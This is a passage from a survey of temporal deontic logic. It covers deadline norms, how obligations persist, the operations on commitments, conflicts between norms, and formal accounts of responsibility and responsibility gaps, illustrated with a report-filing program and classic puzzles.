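| Example | Kind of norm | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| pay within 30 days of the invoice | achievement | the duty continues |
| deliver a wedding cake before the wedding | achievement | the duty ends |
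| keep a positive balance for 30 days | maintenance | the duty ends |
| return a product within 30 days | permission | the permission ends |

They write each type as a few rules that allow exceptions. For the invoice, one rule creates a duty to pay from the day the invoice arrives, with no end date. Another ends the duty the day after payment. A third records a violation if the duty still exists on day 31. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the duty ends on day 21 and no violation follows. If the customer doesn't pay, the violation on day 31 can trigger a further duty to pay a fine, while the original duty continues. For the cake, the rule that creates the duty also makes it end at the wedding.

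The sanction for breaking a duty need not be a new duty. A bank may block the account of a customer whose balance becomes negative, and a couple whose cake was never delivered may no longer have to pay for it. For guests who arrive after dinner, the only sanction is missing the meal. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) also includes *punctual* obligations, which an agent must fulfil as soon as they arise.

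### Clock time

Contracts usually set deadlines relative to an event, such as "within ten days of the invoice". In *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013) represent a norm with such a deadline by a trigger, a required result and the time allowed. The norm (*paid*, *receipt*, 1) means that once the buyer has paid, the seller must provide a receipt within one day. When the trigger becomes true, the norm creates an obligation whose deadline is the current time plus the time allowed.

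When a deadline is counted from a trigger rather than set as a fixed date, the modeller has to decide whether repeating the trigger moves the deadline. Suppose everyone has to leave a building within ten minutes when the alarm rings. The deadline shouldn't keep moving while the alarm rings. If the order comes over a loudspeaker instead and is repeated two minutes later, the deadline arguably does move by two minutes. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore let the modeller specify which norms *block* later ones and which *cancel* earlier ones. The alarm norm blocks itself and the announcement norm cancels itself. A user who asks A twice for a report "within the hour" would have to decide whether the second request cancels the first or is blocked by it.

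Cancellation could bring back endless postponement, since someone could keep renewing a deadline just before it expired. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule this out by requiring every chain of such shifts to be finite. They also require time to pass every bound, because otherwise infinitely many steps could fit in before the deadline and it would never arrive. Under these conditions, if norms can cancel only themselves, an unfulfilled obligation eventually leads to a violation. The violation stays on record with its deadline, so a teacher can deduct marks for each day that an assignment is late. However, the violation may be recorded late, because a monitor that checks once an hour can detect it almost an hour after it happens.

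*GUCON*, a language for policies on data use, originally had no temporal properties for obligations. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) adds a start time and a deadline, at least one of which must be a specific time. In the paper's example, the obligation starts when a patient's hospital stay ends, and the deadline is exactly 12 hours later.

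*Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024) observes that most temporal deontic logics still treat time as a series of steps. One exception is timed contract automata, which the paper analyses for conflicts between norms. They represent a contract as a machine that moves between states, with clocks to measure time. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) found that definitions designed for stepwise time do not carry over to continuous time, partly because an action can no longer take exactly one step and must have a duration. They developed a new framework for continuous time.

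Dignum and colleagues point out that continuous time also allows a violation to be established before the deadline, once the agent can no longer achieve the result in time. If A waits at m2, nothing can deliver the report by time 3, and a monitor could record the violation between m2 and time 3. The monitor would then treat A like the borrower who burns the library book, whose violation is certain long before the due date.

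## How do standing commitments continue, end and change?

A company tells its support program, A, to be polite to customers at all times. The instruction could give A one duty that covers all its replies, or a separate duty for each reply. Suppose A sends one reply per step, and let *polite* be true at a moment if the reply that has just gone out was polite. With G′ for "now and always from now on", the two readings are

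- O_A G′X *polite*: A is obliged to be always polite;
- G′O_A X *polite*: A is always obliged to be polite.

If A composes each reply separately and a polite reply is the only permitted choice at every moment, A is always obliged to be polite. But it is never obliged to be always polite, because no present choice guarantees the tone of later replies. A can also have the second kind of obligation without the first. If A can switch on an irreversible filter that makes all its replies polite, and doing so is the only permitted choice, A is obliged to be always polite. But if A leaves the filter off and the modeller permits rude replies from then on, A is not always obliged to be polite.

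The company presumably wants the second formula, which gives A a new duty after each rude reply, so that one rude reply on Monday doesn't free A to be rude on Tuesday.

The logic of Soldà and colleagues cannot express this distinction. It describes one course of events at a time, and its obligation operator O distributes over every temporal operator. A present duty about tomorrow is therefore equivalent to a duty that holds tomorrow, and so are the two politeness formulas to each other. Soldà and colleagues do not place whole temporal formulas inside a duty, partly because a duty to pay by January would then entail a duty to pay by February, by March and so on. One payment would fulfil any number of unstated duties, and nobody could count the duties an agent had kept or broken.

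### Duties that carry over

Rong and Ding's conditions on permitted choices each concern a single moment. Nothing in their logic makes a duty that A fails to meet today hold tomorrow, so the modeller has to supply it again at each moment. The *persistence principle* does this in general. With F′ for "now or later", it is

(O F′φ ∧ ¬φ) → X O F′φ.

If φ ought to happen now or later but doesn't happen now, then at the next moment it still ought to happen now or later.

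The principle is easy to violate. Let O mean "true on all ideal histories", and let *sends* be true only at the moment when A sends the report. Suppose that A sends it only at time 2 on the one ideal history, but in fact does nothing at time 2. At time 3 there is no more sending on the ideal history, so O F′ *sends* is false. A no longer has the duty, because an ideal agent would already have sent the report.

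Broersen and Brunel repair this by counting only the ideal histories that share the actual past. Suppose there is a second ideal history, on which A sends the report at time 4. Once A has let time 2 pass, only this second history counts, and the duty persists. If there is no second ideal history, A has violated a duty about the present moment. The semantics then moves to a lower level of ideality, where the best remaining histories set the standard. Duties are certain to persist only if no duty about the present has been violated. After a violation, whether they persist depends on how the modeller ranks the imperfect histories. An unpaid invoice still ought to be paid, so late payment ranks above no payment, but a wedding cake delivered the day after the wedding may rank no higher than no cake.

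*Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* treats the inheritance of unmet duties as a problem that arises when people verify security policies.

The 2004 deadline operator doesn't have to be changed to make obligations persist. O(ρ ≤ δ) ∧ ¬ρ → X O(ρ ≤ δ) is already valid, so an obligation to achieve ρ by δ carries over to the next moment if ρ is not yet true. This is because the operator requires a violation marker on every history that reaches δ without ρ, and every history through the next moment also passes through the present one, so the requirement still covers it.

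The persistence principle assumes that nobody interferes. If a user cancels the report or a new privacy rule forbids it, the principle gives the wrong result, because A's duty should end even though A hasn't met it. If a manager asks for a second report, the result is incomplete, because the principle doesn't determine which new duties arise.

### Interest until the loan is repaid

Many standing duties come with a condition that ends them. In Rong and Ding's example, someone borrows money with no fixed date for repaying the principal, and owes interest every year until then. Let *repaid* mean that the borrower has repaid the principal, and *interest* that the borrower is paying this year's interest. Their formula is

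U(*repaid*, O_a[a] *interest*).

Rong and Ding explain U(φ, ψ) informally as φ holding until ψ does, but in their formal truth clause and their axiom for U, ψ holds until φ does. The loan formula fits the formal clause. Under the informal reading, it would mean that the principal is repaid until a duty to pay interest begins.

The axiom shows how the formula works from year to year:

U(φ, ψ) ↔ φ ∨ (ψ ∧ X U(φ, ψ)).

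Suppose the borrower repays in year 2. In years 0 and 1 the principal is outstanding, so the borrower must owe interest and the formula must hold again the next year. In year 2 the goal is reached and the formula requires nothing more, not even that the duty to pay interest stop. A complete contract therefore needs another clause that ends this duty on repayment.

This "until" is *strong*, so it requires the borrower to repay at some time. A lender can't infer from a contract that this will happen. Saying that the terms are settled doesn't help, because □U(*repaid*, O_a[a] *interest*) is false from the day of the loan if the borrower could default.

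A weak "until" removes the forecast:

W(φ, ψ) = U(φ, ψ) ∨ G′ψ.

W satisfies the same year-by-year equation as U, but it is also true if ψ holds forever and φ never does. So W(*repaid*, O_a[a] *interest*) is true of a borrower who never repays and owes interest forever. The formula doesn't oblige anyone to repay the principal, so that duty needs a separate formula, preferably with a deadline.

If the lender forgives the debt in year 1, the interest stops although the borrower hasn't repaid, so even the weak formula is false. The modeller can change the goal to *repaid* ∨ *forgiven*, but has to anticipate forgiveness.

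### The life cycle of a commitment

A commitment begins when someone creates it. It may be conditional at first and become active once the condition holds, as when A commits to file a report if the user sends the figures. It can then end because the debtor fulfils or breaks it, or because someone lifts it.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, treats these changes as operations on commitments. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a content and a *context group*, the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes between the two parties. There are six operations:

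- *Create* brings a commitment into being, typically when an agent takes on a role or follows a policy.
- *Discharge* happens when the content becomes true.
- *Cancel* is the debtor's withdrawal, subject to the group's policies.
- *Release* lets the debtor off, and either the creditor or the group can do it.
- *Delegate* moves the commitment to a new debtor. The new debtor or the group can do it.
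- *Assign* moves it to a new creditor. The present creditor, if authorized, or the group can do it.

The distinction between cancelling and releasing matters for promises because a promisor who could cancel at will would hardly have promised anything, whereas a promisee can always release the promisor. Singh leaves the limits on cancelling to policies, which range from "never" to "whenever the debtor likes". The rule for delegation is more doubtful because it allows server B to take over A's report without asking the user, who may have trusted A but not B.

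Singh leaves time out of the 1999 account, so it lists what can happen to a commitment but not when. Soldà and colleagues add the timing with what they call a *repeater*, an atomic statement attached to a duty and a set of stopping conditions. The duty applies while the repeater holds, and the repeater holds again at the next step unless a stopping condition has occurred or there is evidence that someone has cancelled it. A maintenance duty stops only at its deadline, and an achievement duty also stops when the agent fulfils it.

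| Change | O_A φ in Rong and Ding | Lorini's commitment | O(ρ ≤ δ), 2004 version | Singh's operations | Repeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | by a choice | by a choice | by a choice, if stit is added | create | by a rule |
| Fulfilment | duty becomes trivial | duty ends | duty becomes trivial | discharge | duty ends |
| Release | by a choice | only if part of the content | only if part of the content | release | by a cancellation rule |
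| Violation | visible only as it happens | permanent marker | marker at the deadline | no operation | visible at the deadline |

All of these formalisms can express a conditional commitment with an ordinary "if ... then", but only Singh's later notation, C(r, u), puts the condition inside the commitment itself. The operator O can easily express a change of debtor from A to B, as X(¬O_A φ ∧ O_B φ). Because O_A doesn't specify a creditor, a change of creditor is not as easy to express.

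### Release inside the tree

Definitions based on violation have trouble with release. The report example can be extended with a history h6 in which A waits at m1, the user then withdraws the request, and no report arrives. Nobody has a complaint, so h6 has no marker at time 3. But O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) requires a marker on every history through m1 that reaches time 3 without a report, so adding h6 makes it false at m1. The possibility of a later release has removed A's present duty. This follows from persistence, because if unmet duties always carry over, a duty that could lapse tomorrow without being met cannot hold today. Lorini's definition of commitment has the same fault because it also quantifies over all histories.

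One remedy is to make release part of the content: O(*filed* ∨ *released* ≤ *time3*). This formula is true at m1 again, since h6 now meets the duty. But it describes A as having promised "a report or a release", and A could keep that promise by pestering the user until she released it.

Broersen's 2006 definition handles this case better. It makes the duty false only if A has a strategy that is certain to miss the deadline without a penalty. At m1, A has no such strategy, because it cannot make the user release it, and waiting twice could still lead to a penalty on h4 or h5. After the release, A has such a strategy, so the duty ends. O_A φ also handles this case, because the modeller labels the permitted choices separately at each moment. The user's power to release A from a duty to try is written ◇[U]X ¬O_A *try*, where *try* means that A is trying to file.

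The alternative is to leave release out of the tree and change the model when a release happens. Before the release, the model contains only h1 to h5 and the duty holds. Afterwards, it is replaced by a new model that lacks the markers for a missing report. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) develops a logic of this general kind, in which an update changes the code of norms in force.

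Updating suits changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new law, because the modeller doesn't need a branch for each one. But a model with no branch for a release can't be used to reason about whether the user could grant one. To state a power, the language has to express that some action of the user would end the duty. Rong and Ding discuss three logics that treat normative change as an update or as the effect of an action. Two of them cannot quantify over actions, and the third can only list the actions in one model of events, but ◇[U]X works in any tree. So it seems sensible to put changes that the parties can make, such as release, into the tree, and to keep updates for changes to the rules.

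Under the repeater, a duty continues only by default, so the modeller can add a cancellation rule without rewriting the rule that created the duty. In Soldà and colleagues' example, people who test positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative, but the end of the lockdown cancels the duty. The rule that created the duty remains, so anyone who tests positive a week later must go into quarantine. If someone tests positive at the same step as the lockdown ends, the rules both create and cancel the same duty, and the theory has no model. A real policy would need to specify which rule takes priority.

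### Duties that arise from a breach

Violating a duty often creates another. Chisholm's puzzle, about the man who ought to help his neighbours but doesn't, is the standard test.

Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, describes how an informal argument reaches a contradiction. A man ought to go to help his neighbours, and it ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming, so he ought to tell them. But if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and he isn't going. Pasotti would reject the inference that he ought to tell them, because it assumes that the man will do what he ought.

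Placing the acts in time helps if the secondary duty comes after the breach. In the earlier case of the late report, A's duty to warn the user begins only once the deadline has passed, so it never conflicts with the duty to file on time. But in Chisholm's story, the man should tell his neighbours before he goes, when it is still open whether he will go.

This version is harder to handle in stit, because present duties are the same on every history through a moment. Suppose we write the two conditionals as "if he will go, he ought to tell them" and "if he will not go, he ought not to tell them", with an Ockhamist "will". He then has a duty to tell them on the histories where he goes and a duty not to tell them on the histories where he stays, so he has both duties on every history through the moment. These duties contradict each other even without the premise that he ought to go.

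Horty's conditional duties avoid this, because they compare choices only among the histories where the condition holds. Give the four possible histories these values:

| | Goes | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| Tells | 10 | 0 |
| Says nothing | 6 | 3 |

The man first decides whether to tell them and then whether to go. At the first choice, neither option dominates, since telling could lead to 10 or 0 and silence to 6 or 3, so he has no unconditional duty either way. Given that he goes, he ought to tell them, because 10 is more than 6. Given that he stays, he ought to say nothing, because 3 is more than 0. When he later decides whether to go, going is better whether or not he told them. This makes the sentences of the puzzle consistent, although the duty to go begins only when he can act on it.

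*A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (Van Berkel, 2023) gives an example that, like the late report, needs more than two values. John and Paul each ought to try to work things out. If both try, each then ought to thank the other. If neither tries, they ought to get help from their friends. Van Berkel uses graded values to support all these duties. Histories on which both try are worth 3 or 4, and those on which neither tries are worth at most 2.

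Suppose that every history is worth 0 or 1. If it is possible to violate the duty to give thanks, some history on which both John and Paul try must be worth 0. John's duty to try requires that, when Paul tries, every history on which John tries is worth at least as much as every history on which he doesn't. So all histories on which only Paul tries are worth 0. By the same argument about Paul's duty, all histories on which only John tries are worth 0. John's duty also applies when Paul doesn't try, so the histories on which neither tries can't be worth more than those on which only John tries, and must all be worth 0 too. Getting help is therefore no better than not getting it, and there is no longer a duty to get help.

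A logic without temporal operators can't reveal this problem. Van Berkel counts seven semantics, some two-valued and some many-valued, that validate exactly the same formulas in the logic without those operators.

Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* ranks courses of action directly, using rules of the form "if the agent follows this course of action, it ought to follow that one". For example, a household robot may have one rule against touching an antique vase and another requiring it to be gentle whenever it must move the vase. The rules rank the situations the robot can reach, and it plans to reach the highest-ranked ones. Some rules concern earlier or later actions, which covers Chisholm's case.

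### When two commitments conflict

Commitments that were compatible when an agent made them can become incompatible through delay. Suppose A owes one report to user U and another to user W, both by time 3, and can file one report per step. At time 1 it can still file both, but if it waits one step, it can file only one.

Both deadline duties still hold at time 2, and it is settled that the violation marker will appear at time 3. If the two duties share a marker, A has no reason to file even one report, because the marker will appear anyway. A separate marker for each user distinguishes failing one user from failing both.

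O_A cannot hold for both reports at time 2, as with the single free slot that A promised to two users. But the modeller can permit A to file either report and forbid it to wait. A then has the duty O_A X(*filed for U* ∨ *filed for W*), which seems to capture what A ought to do all things considered. Claßen and Delgrande distinguish such all-things-considered duties from *prima facie* ones, which hold unless something outweighs them.

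In the repeater logic, A can't have a duty that leaves it free to choose between the reports. The logic makes O(φ ∨ ψ) equivalent to Oφ ∨ Oψ, so a duty to file one report or the other becomes either a duty to file U's or a duty to file W's. Soldà and colleagues adopt this equivalence to avoid a puzzle of Alf Ross's, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

The logic of Soldà and colleagues allows some direct conflicts between norms. Suppose people in quarantine must report it before they test negative, but anyone who is breaking quarantine must not report it. Someone who puts off reporting, breaks quarantine and then tests negative both must and must not report. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. Their logic allows it once the facts specify whether the person reports, because one of the two norms has then been violated. Without that information,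 the conflict still makes the theory inconsistent.

Dropping the axiom that duties never conflict isn't enough to accommodate conflicts. If A ought to do φ and ought to do ¬φ, it ought to do both, and since a contradiction implies everything, A ought to do everything. Lou Goble blocks this by restricting *inheritance*, the rule that whatever follows from a duty is also a duty. His logics derive too little unless the user adds premises. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, remove the need for those premises by strengthening the logics adaptively, so that a conclusion can be withdrawn later in a proof.

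Such logics prevent a conflict from spreading, but they don't determine whether U or W takes priority. Singh's policies can, by specifying that A can cancel one commitment only after it has cancelled another. If A may cancel its commitment to W only after cancelling the one to U, then W's report has priority, and A may disappoint U rather than W.

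## When a commitment is broken, what makes the agent responsible?

The deadline duty O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) requires a violation marker on h3, h4 and h5, but breaking its promise doesn't by itself make A responsible for the missing report. On h3, A tried to file, but the server was down. On h4, it waited although the server was up. On h5, it waited while the server was down, so trying would have failed too.

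*Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) distinguishes two senses of responsibility. *Forward-looking* responsibility is a duty, such as a student's duty to hand in an essay. *Backward-looking* responsibility is what a judge tries to establish when asking who did the killing. A's promise created a forward-looking responsibility, and the missing report raises the question of who is responsible in the backward-looking sense.

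### Testing the three histories

By one criterion, the deliberative stit, A is responsible if it saw to it that there would be no report. Waiting at m2 guarantees this, because the report is missing on both h4 and h5. The failure wasn't already settled at m2, because there is a report on h2. Trying doesn't guarantee the failure, since it can lead to h2 as well as h3. So A saw to the failure on h4 and h5 but not on h3.

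Many philosophers also require that the agent could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov (2025) build their definition on this principle in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They credit it to Harry Frankfurt, although his 1969 paper argued against it. Frankfurt imagined a man who decides by himself to do something, unaware that a bystander would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man couldn't have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible for it. A's position on h5 is partly similar, since it waited without knowing that trying was useless.

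"Could have prevented it" is also ambiguous. It may mean that A had a choice that guaranteed the report whatever the server did, or only that another choice would have led to the report, given how the server actually behaved. One can also apply the criterion at either m2 or m1, where A could have filed immediately. The table adds a test for knowledge and assumes that A knows the effects of waiting.

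| Criterion | h3: tried, server down | h4: waited, server up | h5: waited, server down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saw to the failure at m2 | no | yes | yes |
| A could have guaranteed the report at m2 | no | no | no |
| Another choice at m2 would have brought the report, given the server's actual state | no | yes | no |
| A could have guaranteed the report at m1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A knowingly saw to the failure at m2 | no | yes | yes |

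Only the choice at m1 can be held against A on h3. On h5, the verdict depends on whether A is responsible for what its choice guaranteed or for the difference its choice made. The first and last rows agree here, but they would differ if A had mistaken the command to wait for one that queues the report, because A would still have seen to the failure, but unknowingly. The tree doesn't show what A intended, so the modeller has to add that.

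### What the agent knew and intended

Broersen distinguished three kinds of responsibility in 2011. An agent is *causally* responsible if it brought the outcome about, *informationally* responsible if it did so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally. Ramírez Abarca illustrates them with three drivers who fail to stop for children at a crossing. The first chooses to keep going and is motivationally responsible. The second keeps going because a terrorist in the car is threatening the driver's family, and is informationally responsible because the driver acts knowingly but not intentionally. The third steps on the brake after a hacker has swapped the pedals, and is only causally responsible.

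Ramírez Abarca writes each kind as a formula, with one version for contributions and one for omissions. K_i φ means that agent i knows that φ, and I_i φ means that i intends φ in acting now.

| Responsibility of i for φ | By contribution | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | K_i[i]φ ∧ ◇K_i[i]¬φ | φ ∧ K_i¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇K_i[i]¬φ |
| Motivational | the informational formula and I_i[i]φ | the informational formula and I_i¬[i]¬φ |

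Agent i causally contributes to φ only if i guaranteed φ and could have guaranteed ¬φ at the same moment. A never meets both conditions for the missing report, because at m1 it could guarantee only success and at m2 only failure. So A isn't responsible under this definition, even on h4, where it made no attempt while the server was up. Ramírez Abarca calls the definition lenient on blameworthy agents and invites readers to weaken it. Replacing ◇[i]¬φ with ◇¬φ gives the deliberative stit again, under which A is responsible on h4 and h5.

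The formulas for omission are much stricter. At m1, A knowingly declined to guarantee the report when it could knowingly have guaranteed it, so it is informationally responsible on all three histories. It may even be motivationally responsible. Suppose A intends to wait at m1 so that it can include the latest figures, and plans to file at m2. Waiting implies not guaranteeing the report, and in this logic an agent intends whatever its intended act implies, so A also intends not to guarantee the report. If the server then fails, as it does on h3, A has the most serious kind of responsibility by omission. That can't be right, because an agent can intend to wait without intending to fail. Requiring I_A φ, an intention that the report be missing, would exclude this case.

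The three kinds come from Broersen's analysis of *mens rea*, the criminal-law term for the guilty mind that accompanies a guilty act. American law grades states of mind, and Ramírez Abarca proposes a formula for each.

| Grade | In law | Proposed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | the result was the actor's conscious aim | knew of the duty, and knowingly and intentionally saw to the breach |
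| Knowingly | the actor was certain of the result | knew of the duty and knowingly saw to the breach |
| Recklessly | the actor was aware of the circumstances but went ahead | believed there was a duty, did something that guarantees the breach, and believed that it might |
| Negligently | a reasonable person would have been aware | did something that guarantees the breach, as a reasonable agent would have known |
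| Strict liability | state of mind doesn't matter | saw to the breach and could have prevented it |

The formula for recklessness has two faults. First, it covers only acts that make the harm certain, whereas a reckless act usually just makes it more likely. Waiting at m1 is a gamble on the server, but it isn't reckless by this definition because the report still arrives on h2. Second, the belief condition excludes almost nothing. It requires the agent to believe it possible that "if I do this, the breach follows", and this conditional is true whenever the agent does something else. An agent meets the condition just by believing it has an alternative. Changing the conditional to "I do this *and* the breach follows" would fix the second fault but not the first.

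Strict liability is meant to be the easiest grade to prove, but it uses the lenient formula for causal contribution, so A is not strictly liable on any of the three histories.

### Causes and interference

Stit is a poor theory of causing because, under independence, an agent sees to only what nobody else could have blocked. If A guarantees φ, no other agent can have a choice at that moment that guarantees ¬φ, since some history would then lie in both choice cells. Canavotto gives an example in which Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have hit Alice's arm, stands petrified. Because Beth could have saved Dan, Alice's shot didn't guarantee his death, so under stit she didn't see to it.

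Canavotto adds types of action to stit, and a relation of *opposing* between them. For example, hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting. An action is *expected* to result in φ if φ follows whenever the agent performs the action and nothing opposes it. Alice's shot is expected to kill Dan. Beth's standing still isn't expected to kill him, because he survives if Alice doesn't shoot.

An action expected to produce the outcome must then pass a test of whether it actually caused it. It passes the *but-for* test if the outcome would not have happened had the agent acted differently and everyone else acted the same. It passes the *NESS* test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") if it belongs to a set of actual actions that was sufficient for the outcome and included no unnecessary ones. Canavotto calls an agent *strongly* responsible if its action passes the but-for test and *plainly* responsible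 if it passes the NESS test. Both kinds of responsibility also require that the agent had an alternative and that the outcome was not already settled.

Suppose that at m2 the server being down opposes A's attempt. Trying is then expected to produce the report, while waiting and the server being down are each expected to result in no report.

| | h2: report arrives | h3: no report | h4: no report | h5: no report |
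|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | strongly and plainly | not responsible | strongly and plainly | plainly only |
| B | not responsible | strongly and plainly | not responsible | plainly only |

These verdicts match common sense better than those of ordinary stit. On h2, A gets credit for the report even though it never guaranteed it. On h4, the failure is A's doing. On h5, A's waiting and the server's being down were each enough to prevent the report, so both pass the NESS test, though neither passes the but-for test. However, the verdicts depend on what the modeller says opposes what. Without the opposition between "down" and "try", A would lose its credit on h2.

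The server is strongly responsible on h3 by the logic's definition, though nobody would blame a server. Jiang and Naumov give a similar human example. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind him was too heavy to stop in time. The collision broke the uncle's neck. By their definition he alone is responsible for it, because he could have prevented it by driving on and the lorry driver could not have prevented it at all, even though the uncle was the one trying to obey the law.

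These logics formalize how outcomes depend on agents' choices, but they don't settle whether an AI system can properly be blamed. A modeller can write K_A and I_A for a program, but this doesn't show that the program knows or intends anything in the sense that blame requires. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

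### Luck and omissions

A makes the same choices on h2 and h3. It promises, waits and then tries, so whether it breaks its promise depends only on the server. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when people are judged differently because of something outside their control. Under the formulas for omission, A is subject to moral luck because it is responsible at m1 on h3 but not on h2, where no report is missing.

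One can avoid this luck by judging A's choices against the duties it had at the time, such as the duty to try at m2. A is then equally at fault on h4 and h5, even though trying would have helped only on h4. On both histories, A is responsible for not trying, and [A]¬*try* ∧ ◇[A]*try* is true at m2.

Canavotto illustrates attempts with an example in which Alice and Carl both fire at Dan, but Diana runs in front of Carl's bullet and only Alice's hits Dan. Carl is *potentially* responsible because his shot was expected to kill Dan, although it didn't contribute to the death. Canavotto compares this to attempted murder. The comparison fails if Alice stays at home, because Dan then lives and potential responsibility requires that the outcome occur. Carl would no longer count as potentially responsible, even though he did the same thing. Dropping that requirement would give a better account of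 attempts.

Ramírez Abarca gives luck less weight in praise and blame when the agent's information was poor. For example, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft but have no subjective duty to do so. They therefore deserve less blame for leaving both open and losing one miner, and less praise for guessing correctly, than if they had also had the subjective duty. False beliefs can also excuse an agent, as they did the anaesthetist with the misleading chart.

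The two theories differ more sharply on omissions. Beth's standing still passes both of Canavotto's causal tests, but she isn't responsible, because standing still wasn't expected to kill Dan. Canavotto notes that this agrees with Anglo-American criminal law, which punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty of care or had created the danger. A police officer on duty would be liable in Beth's place. But the operator doesn't include duties, so under it the officer, like a bystander, isn't responsible. Nor would a monitoring program be responsible if it had promised to stop a faulty agent and did nothing, as long as the agent might have behaved well anyway.

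Beth does satisfy Ramírez Abarca's formula for causal omission, because Dan died and she could have guaranteed that he wouldn't. But Alice satisfies it for the same reason, and neither satisfies the formula for contribution, so one needs their duties to tell them apart. Dominance doesn't distinguish their duties if Dan's survival is all that matters, because hitting Alice's arm is then Beth's only optimal choice, and she ought to do it even as a bystander. With labelled permissions, the modeller can require intervention only from someone who has taken on the duty, just as a promise requires action only from the person who made it.

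### When no one agent is responsible, or several are

A group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. In one of Canavotto's examples, Alice and Carl push Dan off a cliff, and neither push would have been enough alone. Neither push was expected to kill him, so neither person is responsible, but together they are strongly and plainly responsible. If they shoot him instead and each shot is enough, each person is plainly responsible but the pair is not, because the pair's action contains more than was needed. If three people push him and any two pushes are enough, every pair is plainly responsible, but no individual is, and the trio isn't either.

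Ramírez Abarca discusses an example from Hein Duijf in which a three-member committee grants tenure only for excellence in research, service and teaching. Each member thinks the candidate fails on a different criterion, so all three oppose tenure. But each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the candidate gets tenure. No member guaranteed this result, and none could have guaranteed the opposite, because the other two could always outvote them. On the but-for test, however, every member is a cause, because any of them could have prevented tenure by changing one "yes" to "no".

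Jiang and Naumov study when such situations arise if agents act in a fixed order and each sees the earlier choices. A *mechanism* consists of n agents, the variables v_i that each agent sets to true or false, and a condition γ that ought to hold. Agent i is responsible if γ ends up false and, given the choices made before its turn, the following was true:

∃v_i ∀v_{i+1} … ∀v_n γ.

In words, agent i had a choice that would have guaranteed γ whatever the later agents did. A mechanism has a *responsibility gap* if γ can fail with nobody responsible. It has *diffusion of responsibility* if γ can fail with two or more agents responsible, each of whom can blame another.

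The last step of the report example has a gap in either order.

| Who acts first at the last step | h3: tried, server down | h4: waited, server up | h5: waited, server down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B is responsible | nobody | nobody |
| B | nobody | A is responsible | nobody |

If A goes first and tries, the server can secure the report by being up. If A waits, the server cannot secure the report, and A could not have secured it alone. Jiang and Naumov find the same pattern in death-row clemency, which in many American states needs the support of both a board and the governor. If the board refuses to support an innocent prisoner, neither party is responsible for the execution by this definition, although under stit the board saw to it.

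Adding a backup program C that acts last and can always file the report closes the gap, because C could have prevented any failure. But it also introduces diffusion of responsibility, because B and C are both responsible if A tries first, the server then goes down, and C does nothing.

Changing the order in which agents choose can sometimes leave exactly one agent responsible for a failure, rather than none or several. Suppose a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, must include a man and a woman in the same colour, and each member chooses red, white or blue. If they choose at the same time and all pick different colours, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, and neither man matches her, both men are responsible because either could have done so. If Ann chooses last and matches neither man, only she is responsible.

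Jiang and Naumov's theorem concerns the difficulty of checking a mechanism when γ is given as a Boolean formula:

- deciding whether it is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete;
- deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete;
- deciding whether it is free of both is Π₂-complete.

A typical Π₂ problem is whether for every x there is a y that makes a formula true. Π₃ adds a further "for every z". No quick general test exists for any of the three properties unless P = NP. Surprisingly, checking for both faults is, as far as anyone knows, easier than checking for gaps alone. This is because, for exactly one agent to be responsible, the first agent able to secure γ must settle the matter by its choice, whatever later agents do, and that condition is simpler to check. The difficulty also depends on the formula being compact. If the whole tree of choices is written out instead, a computer can find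 gaps in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

Two other papers show that requiring one responsible agent for every outcome restricts how a group can make decisions. An *elected dictatorship* is a procedure in which, whatever course it takes, some agent at some step can settle the decision either way. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that with perfect information these are exactly the procedures without gaps. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a procedure in which agents decide in turn can avoid diffusion only if it is an elected dictatorship, and with two agents only if it is an outright dictatorship. Jiang and Naumov's mechanisms are less restricted, because someone must be responsible only for outcomes that violate γ. For example, if fish die only when two factories both pollute a river,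 there is no gap, although neither factory alone can kill the fish.

### Agents whose choices are linked

Most of these verdicts assume the independence of agents. Canavotto's refinement keeps this assumption and allows one agent to interfere with another's success, as the server does with A's attempt, but not with another's choice.

AI agents can break the independence assumption in ways that people seldom do. Suppose a user gives the same task to A and to an exact copy, A′, and both run deterministically on the same input. Either both file or both wait, so no history contains A filing while A′ waits. If the modeller drops independence but keeps the stit operator, A's filing guarantees that A′ files, and vice versa. Each then "sees to" the other's act, though neither influenced the other. It would be better to treat the two copies as one agent, since there is only one choice to attribute.

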